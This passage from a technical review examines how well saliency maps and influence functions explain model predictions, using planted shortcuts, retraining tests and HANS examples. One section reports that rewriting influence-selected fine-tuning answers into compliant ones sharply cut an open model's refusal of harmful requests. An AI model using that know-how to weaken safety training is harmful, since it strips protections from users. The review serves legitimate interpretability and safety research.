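In all of these tests the researchers knew what they were looking for, which a developer with a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with images, including X-rays of hands and knees. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They accepted a model as reliant on the signal only if adding it to other images switched the model's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them. For comparison, they trained normal models whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time when the signal was added.

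Heat maps of images with the tag highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map of the tag alone (1 is a perfect match) ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But the similarity was also 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models, which ignored the tag. On a dog-breed task, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that used the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

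Influence functions detected all three signals, including the blur, when the test image contained the signal. In those cases, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it. This gives some support, for images only, to the idea that training examples can reveal patterns that a heat map shows poorly.

The results were worse when the test images did not contain the signal. The classes of the top-ranked training images did not differ significantly between the normal and the reliant model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that neither heat maps nor influence functions reliably reveal an unknown signal. For heat maps, part of this conclusion needs no experiment, because a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight one. The similarity scores are harder to interpret. For most methods, the two kinds of model produced maps of clean hand X-rays with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which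 is weak by the paper's own scale. The maps differed, but a developer has no normal model to compare with and could not tell from the difference what was wrong.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective. It also compares explanations from models that rely on the signal with those from normal models, without naming the signal, but it uses a measure that applies to every type of explanation.

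Looking for predictions that are unusual for the model may be more practical. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for classifiers that take an image and a text as input. It divides each prediction into shares for the image, the text and their interaction, then flags predictions whose shares differ from the model's usual ones. A planted line of text raised the average text share from 41.2% to 72.9%. The method flagged 73.8% of the cases with a text shortcut and all those with an image shortcut, with no false alarms. The shortcut doesn't have to be specified beforehand, but it must appear in the inputs being checked and be rare enough to stand out. Lexical overlap in MNLI would be difficult to detect this way because high overlap is common there.

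### When the model follows another rule

Large language models have existing tendencies that can make a test's answer key unreliable. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues gave six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, prompts containing worked examples of a rule. Most of the examples fit two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. A single example, "vvv" to "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model has to compare this example with at least one other, so Ye and colleagues checked whether each attribution method ranked the "vvv" example among the top two.

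Erasing one example at a time worked best, as expected, because the task was designed to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, gradient size usually did best and Integrated Gradients did worst. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so good results on BERT are weak evidence that these methods will work on models of current size.

Even erasure often missed the decisive example, because the models could sometimes answer correctly without it. In one task, the answer was either the letter in a fixed position or the letter that differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B followed the position rule by default, so it was right 98.0% of the time when that rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the other was. Each rule was correct in half of the prompts, so the model needed the example only about half the time, and erasure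 ranked it first in 56.0% of cases. On the task of adding or doubling, where the default was weaker, it did so in 92.2%. In many of the apparent failures, erasure was probably right to rank the example lower, because it had made no difference.

This limits what a planted rule can show about a natural one. If a method misses a shortcut that a model demonstrably relies on, it should not be trusted to rule out subtler ones in the same kind of model. But planted shortcuts are easier to find than natural ones, which are weaker, overlap with legitimate clues and compete with whatever the model learned in pretraining. For text, there is also least evidence on abstract patterns. Bastings and colleagues deliberately left out lexical overlap because they doubted that a person could recognise such a rule from highlighted words.

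Researchers can know exactly which interactions are present if they plant them in a model's answers instead of its training data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this for audits of how language models answer survey questions for people with different characteristics. It starts with datasets built from real answers of three models, with main effects but no interactions, and then shifts the answers for chosen combinations of characteristics by a known amount. This shows exactly how many of the planted interactions a statistical method finds and how many it falsely reports. It cannot show whether a method would recover a rule that a network had learned, because no network learned the planted interactions.

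Training examples raise a similar problem. If a researcher plants a shortcut in 100 examples, an influence method may not rank those 100 at the top, because each may have little effect by itself, as with the MNLI pairs that support the overlap rule. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines this with models for tabular data that learn entirely from synthetic tasks, so the origin of every task is known. It treats that origin as a clue rather than proof of cause, and also compares the attribution scores with the effect of removing the tasks and retraining. Checking origins and retraining gave clearly different results, since influential tasks could come from the expected source even when retraining did not support the attribution.

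## Tests of influence scores by removing data and retraining

An influence score estimates how a prediction would change if the model had trained on different data. To test a scoring method, researchers remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how far the prediction moves. They compare this with removing equally many random examples, since any loss of data can shift a prediction a little. Unlike tests that use a planted shortcut, this one works on natural data, even if nobody knows which rule the model follows. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and random variation between training runs can also change the prediction.

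### Early tests on BERT

In 2020, Han and colleagues ran the test on BERT classifiers for sentiment and inference, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. For each test input, they removed 10% of the training examples, chosen in one of four ways, and retrained with five random seeds. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, in percentage points.

| Examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
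|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most negative influence | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The examples with the most positive influence scores clearly mattered more than random ones, but the evidence for the most negative examples is weaker. In the inference task, removing the most negative examples raised confidence by 2.01 points, with a reported spread of 1.44, while removing examples with almost no influence raised it by 1.01 points.

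Random removal is also an imperfect control. Examples that support a prediction usually share its label. If all 1,000 removed examples had that label, its share of a balanced dataset would fall from 50% to 44%, and the model would probably become less confident in it whatever the examples contained. A control that removed random examples with the same labels would have separated the effect of label balance from the effect of the examples' content.

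Han and colleagues did not test whether a method that needs less computation would do as well, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues did in 2021, using 50 test inputs from each of SST-2 and MNLI. For each method, they removed the 50 or 500 top-ranked training examples and measured how much the probability of the original prediction fell.

| Method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
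|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Feature distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Feature cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Feature dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| RelatIF | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
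| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' conclusion that all the methods seem effective compared with random removal holds when 500 examples are removed, but not when 50 are. On MNLI, removing the 50 most influential examples had about the same effect as removing 50 random ones, and three other gradient-based methods did slightly worse than random. The similarity methods did best in that test, although they only measure resemblance. When 500 examples were removed from MNLI, influence functions and gradient dot products did best.

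Omitting the parameter Hessian had barely changed the rankings, and it also made little difference to these results. On SST-2, the drop for 500 examples was 0.526 with the Hessian and 0.516 without it. On MNLI, it was 0.407 with the Hessian and 0.446 without it.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also compared each method's ranking on the trained model with its ranking on an untrained, randomly initialised one. A ranking that reflects learning should not correlate with one from an untrained model. On SST-2 the correlation was −0.296 for influence functions and −0.290 for gradient dot products, compared with −0.021 for the normalised versions of both and at most 0.056 for the similarity methods. On MNLI all the correlations were close to zero. A strong correlation of either sign suggests that something other than training shapes the ranking, but a weak correlation is little evidence that the ranking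 reflects learning, because a random ranking would also correlate weakly.

Normalisation probably matters because high-loss training examples have large gradients. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that these examples dominated the unnormalised influence rankings, so many of the same examples ranked highly for different predictions.

### Poor results on large language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million. Retraining such a large language model to check even one score would take too much computation to be practical. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues used tasks in which they expected to know the influential examples in advance. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models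 using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They compared three influence methods with RepSim, which ranks examples by the similarity of the model's internal states.

In one task, the training data contained 20 harmful requests with harmful answers among a varying number of harmless examples. When half of the data was harmful, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first for 92.5% to 95.0% of Llama's harmful responses. With 230 harmless examples, they did so for 0.1% to 7.3% of these responses, compared with 97.7% for RepSim. In another task, Llama learned ten kinds of sentence transformation. The influence methods ranked an example of the right kind first 14% to 39% of the time, and RepSim did so 100% of the time. On arithmetic problems, all four methods scored at least 98%.

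The failure on harmful data is hard to dismiss, because retraining supports the answer key by showing that the harmful examples, as a group, caused the behaviour. The fine-tuned Llama complied with about 90% of harmful test requests when its training data included these examples, compared with 0.48% when they were removed. The influence scores for Llama also did worse than the 8% that random choice would achieve, which suggests a systematic bias. Long gradients could be the cause, since Li and colleagues' formulas do not normalise them.

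The ground truth for the other tasks is weaker, because a training example of one kind may well affect the model's answer to a test example of another kind. Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected, and RepSim's selections worked better on two of the three datasets. But this tests whether the selected examples are enough to train a model for a task, not whether removing them would have changed the original model.

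Researchers have proposed three causes for the failures of influence scores: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a definition of influence based on changes in the model's parameters rather than its behaviour. Grouping the failures by what would fix them is more useful. A method may estimate its target badly, which a better approximation would correct. The target may differ from one training run to the next, in which case researchers need more runs. Or the score may be correct but measure something that does not help the person using it.

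### Poor approximations

Li and colleagues argue that the damped Hessian of a large model is almost useless. The loss has close to zero curvature in most directions, so the inverse of H + λI is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, and the influence function reduces to a gradient dot product. This explains why their methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results, but the argument works only if the curvature is small compared with the damping in the directions where the gradients are large. For example, if λ = 0.1 and one direction has a curvature of 10, the inverse is 1/10.1 ≈ 0.1 in that direction and 1/0.1 = 10 in the flat ones. If the gradients lie mostly along the few curved directions, the Hessian can completely change the ranking of training examples, however many flat directions there are.

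Methods that follow training step by step, such as TracIn, have a different source of error. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested these methods by leaving one example out of one training step, replaying the other steps unchanged, and measuring the change in the final loss. Existing methods derive this change for plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients.

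Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. On GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate they tried, it raised the correlation with retraining results from 0.480 to 0.842. On Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.330 to 0.665, but at a learning rate twelve times higher it rose only from 0.156 to 0.276. Both versions treat each update as approximately linear. A higher learning rate increases the error at each step, and these errors accumulate over later steps, so the estimates are most accurate for examples seen near the end of training. Much of the inaccuracy can be fixed, but a method that works in one training run can fail in another run of the same model.

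For whole datasets, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it for GPT-2 from 100 training runs, each on a different half of the training text. If a positive influence score marks a helpful example, the predicted loss on a test passage after training on a subset S is

−Σ_{z ∈ S} I(z, z′)

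up to a constant and a scale factor. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual losses, averaged over test passages.

The datamodeling score is a good test of influence scores as a whole but a poor test of whether they find an artifact. A random half of MNLI would contain about 1,079 of the 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 50. The retrained models would therefore all be trained on almost the same amount of evidence for the rule. A method could get a high datamodeling score without ranking those pairs correctly, which is one reason to also remove chosen groups of examples.

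Checking whether methods agree needs less computation than retraining. An approximation should at least resemble the method it approximates. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models (7 language models, 5 tasks). The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or word overlap. Methods of the same kind agreed at least moderately on some measures, while methods of different kinds agreed little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found considerably higher correlations for BERT, so their result that faster gradient methods can replace influence functions may not hold for current models.

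The rankings from gradient similarity and influence functions had almost no correlation on average, yet one method's scores could often predict which of two training examples the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of examples without agreeing on the full ranking. But a full ranking consists of such pairwise comparisons, so the correlation and the pairwise predictions should show similar levels of agreement.

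The difference probably comes from signs. One of the correlation measures Schoenegger and Roth use is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also fit a separate prediction rule for each test input, and this rule can learn to reverse the order. Its accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2, so an accuracy of 0.75 means that τ is about +0.5 or −0.5. If the average τ is near zero, the influence ranking must resemble the gradient ranking for some test inputs and its reverse for others. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether an example supported or opposed a prediction. The comparison can't show which ranking was right because it doesn't include retraining on reduced data.

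### Instability between training runs

Retraining on exactly the same data can change a prediction, because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured how this variation affects influence scores, including those from the exact method, which leaves out each example in turn and retrains. When only the initial weights changed, the exact method's scores correlated between runs at just 0.04 in one setting and 0.01 in another. In the first setting, the top-ranked 10% of examples overlapped between runs by about 19%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing the order of the data or the batch size also had large effects.

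This limits how well any influence method can appear to perform. Suppose each measured effect is a stable average effect plus independent noise. Two runs in the first setting correlate at 0.043 (unrounded), so even a method that predicted every average effect exactly would correlate with a single run at only √0.043 ≈ 0.21. Averaging the measured effects over 50 runs would raise this limit to about 0.83. A low correlation with one round of retraining may therefore be due more to noise in the test than to a bad method.

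*LoRIF* (2026) reports a check on that scale. It selected 50 training examples at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, it then trained GPT-2 small once with all the data and once without each example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initialisation and data order, which removes much of the noise from the comparisons. Selecting the examples in advance means that the test covers ordinary examples and not only those at the top of a ranking.

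Using many test inputs cannot make up for too few training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that one retrained model supplies the outputs for all the test inputs, so their errors are correlated. A confidence interval that treats 500 test inputs as 500 independent experiments would therefore be much too narrow. Using too few subsets of the data also adds noise, as do the influence scores when they depend on random projections or on a particular trained model.

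Another response is to measure how training data affects the whole distribution of a model's outputs over possible training runs, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) do in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. An example may make predictions vary more from run to run without changing their average, and a score for the average would miss this. The paper also shows that influence functions are a limiting case of following the training process, without assuming that the loss is convex. This justifies the formula for neural networks better than the original derivation did.

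*f-INE* (2025) instead treats influence as a statistical test, defining an example's influence by how easily one can distinguish the distributions produced by training with and without it. A large difference in a single run is weak evidence of influence if ordinary randomness often produces differences of the same size. However, an average over hypothetical runs may be the wrong measure for someone investigating one deployed model, because that model came from a single run and randomness in that run may partly explain a particular error.

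### Relevant examples without the expected property

Many applications assume that an influential example has the property that explains the prediction. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with the pairs of GPT-2-type models described earlier, in which one model was trained with the sentences that show a chosen property and the other without them. Some of the properties are word interactions, such as the negation that "anymore" usually needs, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Given a correct and an incorrect sentence of this kind, the largest model preferred the correct one 86% of the time. When trained without the sentences that show this pattern, it did so 54% of the time, which is about chance, so those sentences had taught it the pattern.

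They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property, using the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best results were

- 86% for "there are" with words such as "few" and "all"
- up to 51% for "anymore" and similar words, and for word order in questions
- 30% for "himself" and "herself"
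- 35% for facts such as which country a city is in, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia

Keyword search with the standard BM25 formula found sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly and matched the best influence method on question word order, but it did worse on the rest. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, as a user normally would, they got poor results for "anymore" and for "himself" and "herself". A ranking for one prediction reflects everything that contributed to it, and only the comparison with an incorrect sentence isolates the interaction.

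Most of the other highly ranked sentences for the grammatical patterns were related to them in some way. For "The boy hurt himself", a useful sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee", which also matches a pronoun to its noun. For the facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think this bias came from normalisation, the remedy for high-loss examples, because it gives a single name a large weight in a very short text.

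A sentence without the property may still have affected what the model learned, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the retrieved sentences and retrain the model to check. They also used only one random seed. Their results show that we cannot infer a model's rule from a property its influential examples share, but they do not show that the influence scores were wrong.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports the missing retraining test on smaller models. The researchers studied 15 grammatical patterns in five language models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training data. They then retrained from the same initial weights with the same data order. For comparison, they removed random sentences with the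 same lengths and similar word frequencies. They trained 270 models on altered data, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and all five initialisations. The extra loss, averaged over the initialisations, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that BM25 had selected for their shared vocabulary also reduced accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points relative to the original models, compared with only 0.3 points for removing another pattern's influential sentences.

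This is strong evidence that influence scores can find training data that matters even when it does not resemble the test case, including for relations between words. In the 11 patterns where the researchers could measure it, influential sentences met the pattern's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supported the choice of "themselves" over "itself" in a test sentence about patients and a couch. The two sentences share little content, but in both the pronoun refers to a plural subject.

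The result applies to groups of 60,000 sentences, not single sentences, and it does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect. Some of the largest losses were also on patterns the models had barely learned. On one kind of question, the models were right only 31% of the time before any sentences were removed, while guessing would give 50%. For such patterns, the removed sentences may have supported a preference for some feature of the test templates rather than knowledge of the grammar.

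### Correct scores for uninformative questions

An influence score near zero may be correct for a training example with thousands of near-substitutes, such as an MNLI pair that supports the overlap rule. But that score would not help someone find out where a behaviour came from.

Li and colleagues make a related objection, that influence functions measure changes in parameters rather than behaviour. In their experiment, fine-tuning on either harmful or harmless examples moved Llama's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This does not count against influence functions in the way they suggest, because the formula multiplies the change in the parameters by the gradient of the test loss, so equally large changes in different directions can get very different scores. The objection is stronger when applied to the loss, because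 a lower loss on one written refusal does not guarantee that the model will refuse the next request.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of examples from what researchers do with them. They studied whether four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters refuse to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, from those predicted to encourage refusal the most or discourage it the most. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

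Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. These tests should have confirmed the scores, since they are larger versions of the small change that the formula describes. Trying other weights did not produce a regular pattern. Rewriting the same examples had strong effects in both directions. The model refused more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they answered the question. These effects were substantially larger than those of rewriting random examples.

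A second experiment tested refusal of harmful requests. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher is better. Deleting the examples with the most positive influence on refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the influential examples to comply with requests lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. About half of the drop to 0.416 therefore came from rewriting the answers, and the rest came from choosing the examples by influence.

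These results partly support the use of influence functions for large language models. Despite the poor results of deletion, the scores contain real information about which examples are connected to a behaviour. But a rewritten answer has a different gradient from the original, so the success of rewriting does not confirm the effect that the score predicts. Similarly, Meng and colleagues' experiment with edited training reviews shows that changing the selected words could do great damage, but not that the original words had caused the original predictions.

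## Saliency and influence compared on the same predictions

Tests that use planted shortcuts or retraining usually evaluate one family of explanation at a time, so they do not show whether saliency and influence agree about a given prediction. In 2020, Han and colleagues computed both kinds of score for the same inputs to the same BERT classifiers. The scores agreed fairly well on sentiment but not on natural language inference. Han and colleagues attributed the difference to word interactions, but their measurements support only part of that explanation.

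Han and colleagues trained one classifier on 10,000 examples from SST-2 and another on 10,000 pairs from MNLI, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged into "non-entailment". Training changed only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the output layer. The classifiers were right on 89.6% and 84.6% of held-out examples, respectively. The researchers then explained 50 sentiment predictions and 30 predictions on HANS, one for each sentence template. They computed saliency as gradient times input. For each test input, they standardised the 10,000 influence scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

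### Influential examples that share a salient word

If a heat map marks "dreadful" as the main reason for a negative prediction, training reviews with "dreadful" should be among those that support the prediction. For each test input, Han and colleagues took the words with the most positive, the median and the most negative saliency scores and, for each word, averaged the influence of the training examples that contained it. They included only examples with the predicted label, because a word in an example with the opposite label affects the prediction less directly.

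In sentiment, training examples with the most positive word had more influence than the others. In inference, the trend reversed.

Reliance on lexical overlap would explain why the trend disappeared in natural language inference. A model that answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words can learn this from any pair with repeated words, so training pairs that mention a secretary should have no special influence on a test pair about a secretary. But they should not have less influence than other pairs either, so the reversal needs a further explanation.

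Sharing a word is also a crude measure of what two examples have in common. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) compute how much each shared word contributes to a TracIn score by multiplying the gradients for that word's embedding in the two examples. Among inference pairs they wrote to contain "not", the word contributed +0.34 between two entailments with the hypotheses "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read". It contributed −0.05 when one pair used "not" in "not only", although the labels still matched, and Han and colleagues' test does not distinguish between these two cases.

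Yeh and colleagues also found that tasks differed when they removed training examples and retrained the model. One of their rankings scored each training example by the words it shared with the test input and the size of the loss on both. Removing the top examples in this ranking lowered the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.090 for AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, but by 0.004 for MNLI. With their own method, the drops were 0.174 for AG News and 0.198 for MNLI. Both tasks therefore had influential examples, but shared words helped to find them only in topic classification.

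Shared words also predict influence poorly in newer language models. In Schoenegger and Roth's pairwise comparisons, word-overlap and gradient methods never predicted each other's choices with more than 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Deleting a word

In their other comparison, Han and colleagues deleted one word from the test input, recomputed the influence scores, and counted how many of the top training examples stayed at the top. Of 10,000 examples, the top 0.1% is 10 and the top 1% is 100.

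| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | Inference, top 0.1% | Inference, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive saliency | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median saliency | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative saliency | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Han and colleagues expected that deleting the word with the most positive saliency score would change the list of influential training examples most, since it should make the model less confident and might change its answer. Deleting the word with the most negative score should only make the model more confident. The sentiment results fit this expectation, but in natural language inference, deleting the word with the most negative score changed the list more.

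The expectation is only half right, because confidence alone cannot reorder the list. Let p be the probability of the predicted label and d the difference between the model's outputs for the predicted label and the other one. With two labels, the gradient of the test loss is −(1 − p)∇d, so the influence of a training example z is

I(z, z′) = −(1 − p) ∇d(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The factor 1 − p is the same for every training example, so a deletion that changes only p rescales all the scores without changing their order. The order changes if the deletion alters the direction of ∇d, which depends on how the model processes the input. It also changes if the predicted label flips and the scores are recomputed for the new label, which reverses their signs.

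The table also shows more agreement between the two methods than Han and colleagues' conclusion suggests. In both tasks, deleting a word with a large saliency score of either sign changed the influence ranking more than deleting the median word, and the difference was larger in the inference task. The size of a saliency score therefore indicated which words mattered to the ranking, and the two methods differed only on the sign.

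### Interactions or noise

Han and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task. A sentiment model can often rely on single words, while an inference model has to compare words or spans in two sentences. A score for each word cannot express such a comparison, so they suggest that influence functions suit inference better.

This plausibly explains what heat maps leave out, but not the deletion results. Han and colleagues deleted only one word at a time. In the toy model, gradient times input can be right about deleting "bad" alone from "not bad" and wrong only about deleting both words. The same is true of the overlap rule about "judge".

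Chance is a simpler explanation for the reversal. In the inference task, the most positive and most negative words differ by 13 percentage points at the 0.1% cut-off. With 30 inputs, that gap could come from about four lists that changed completely for one word and not at all for the other. In the sentiment task, the gap is 10.4 points, or about five of 50 inputs. The overlap rates have no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether either order would hold in a new sample. The median word in the inference task differs from the other two by much more, 33 and 46 points.

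The saliency method is another likely cause. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, gradient times input did far worse than gradient size, which has no sign. In a sentiment example from Bastings and colleagues, "eastwood" received the highest score of any token from gradient size, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients, so the methods support different answers about whether the model relied on the name. If the sign of gradient times input is unreliable for BERT, that would produce the pattern in the table, where large scores matter but their signs do not. It would explain why the signs worked better for sentiment only if they are less reliable for inference.

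The comparison did not include an interaction score, which would have tested Han and colleagues' explanation more directly. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) provides part of the missing evidence. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans on SNLI and a fact-checking dataset, using BERT and BART. Each pair combined a token or span from one part of the input with one from the other, such as a word in the premise with a word in the hypothesis. For fairness, they gave every method the same number of tokens to delete or keep.

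Deleting the top tokens changed the prediction most often when tokens were ranked by single-token scores. Span-pair scores worked best for finding tokens that preserved the prediction when all others were removed, so interaction scores were not better overall. This is possibly because one deletion can break a comparison between two sentences, while preserving the comparison requires keeping both sides. Sun and colleagues did not compute influence scores, so their results do not show whether interaction scores would agree with influential training examples.

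### The manager and the secretary

Han and colleagues illustrate the advantage of influence functions with the HANS pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted that the first sentence entails the second. The most positive and most negative words in the saliency map don't show that the hypothesis repeats the premise's words.

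Four of the listed training pairs support the prediction and two oppose it. The pair with two identical sentences supports it, and the pair about what John said opposes it. Another supporting pair has the premise "Do it now, think 'bout it later" and the hypothesis "Don't think about it now, just do it." The other opposing pair has the hypothesis "Personal finance and retirement planning are initiatives aimed at raising public awareness". Its premise contains all of those words except "are" but describes initiatives about personal finance, so the hypothesis does not follow.

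The overlap of these six pairs, by a simple word count, ranges from 50% to 100% and averages about 76%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured an average of 40% for randomly chosen MNLI training pairs. Han and colleagues also note that some of the six pairs reverse the order of two spans, as the test pair does. They conclude that the model may have reached the right answer through word overlap rather than the relation between active and passive sentences.

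One supporting pair fits this account poorly. Its premise is "Inverse price caps", its hypothesis is "Inward caps on price", and its label is entailment. Only half of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, and the label looks doubtful. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss, which can bring it to the top of the list regardless of the test input.

### Fitting a curve to overlap

Six pairs could be a lucky selection, so Han and colleagues turned the observation into a measure. For one test input, they plot the lexical overlap of every training pair against its standardised influence s, and fit

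overlap ≈ a + b·s + c·s²

A positive c means that overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. If overlap is unrelated to influence, c should be close to zero.

Both ends should rise because a training pair can either strengthen or weaken the model's association between overlap and entailment. For example, a logistic model whose only feature is a pair's overlap might give entailment a probability of 0.9 when the overlap is complete. It would then predict entailment for a test pair with complete overlap. Apart from factors that are the same for every training pair, a training pair's influence on this prediction is its overlap times the probability the model gives to the wrong label, with a minus sign if the pair is a non-entailment.

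| Training pair | Probability of the wrong label | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap 1.0, entailment | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Overlap 1.0, non-entailment | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Overlap 0.1, entailment | 0.45 | +0.04 |
| Overlap 0.1, non-entailment | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Pairs with complete overlap are at the two ends of the influence ranking, and the others are in the middle. Exceptions to the overlap rule are rare, but each has a strong influence because the model fits it badly. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs would contain about 55 that support the rule and seven that contradict it. A few such exceptions, along with pairs that overlap almost completely, can therefore raise the overlap at the negative end.

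Han and colleagues report these average values of c, in thousandths.

| Test inputs | c for lexical overlap | c for negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 | not given |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | not given |
| 50 natural MNLI pairs | 0.65 | not given |
| HANS entailments, original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| HANS entailments, hypothesis negated | 0.53 | 0.27 |

They take the first two values to mean that the model recognises overlap even when it predicts non-entailment. This improves on the accuracy scores for HANS, which measure a general tendency but not what happened on a single input. However, c cannot show which way overlap pushed the prediction. With two labels, explaining the other label reverses the sign of every influence score s but leaves s² unchanged, so c for any one input would be the same whichever label the model had predicted. The linear coefficient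 b does change sign, so it would be a better indicator of direction.

Han and colleagues conclude from the lower value for natural pairs that the model relies less on overlap outside HANS. This is reasonable, but natural pairs also have less overlap to rely on. One of the 50 has the premise "And uh as a matter of fact he's a draft dodger" and the hypothesis "They dodged the draft, I'll have you know", which share very few words. The measure does not show what the model would do with a natural pair that overlapped completely.

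### Negated hypotheses

Negation can also be an artifact, one that favours non-entailment. To create examples where negation conflicts with overlap, Han and colleagues took the HANS examples labelled entailment and negated each hypothesis by hand. For example, they changed "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor", which made the pair a non-entailment.

For the original pairs, c for negation was −1.13, so training pairs with negations tended to have little influence. After the edit, c for negation rose to 0.27 and c for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53. Han and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the negation and that the two artifacts competed.

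The rise for negation supports the claim that the model detected the negation. The fall for overlap has a simpler explanation than competition between artifacts, because the edit also reduced the test pair's overlap. The premise is "The lawyers saw the professor behind the bankers." It contains all five words of the original hypothesis but only four of the seven in the negated version, since "did", "not" and "see" are new. Overlap therefore drops from 100% to 57%, and the resulting coefficient of 0.53 is close to the 0.65 for natural pairs, which also overlap only partly. Changing "saw" to "did indeed see" would add as many new words without a negation. If c for overlap fell just as far, competition between artifacts would not be needed to explain the result.

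### A smaller effect in a later comparison

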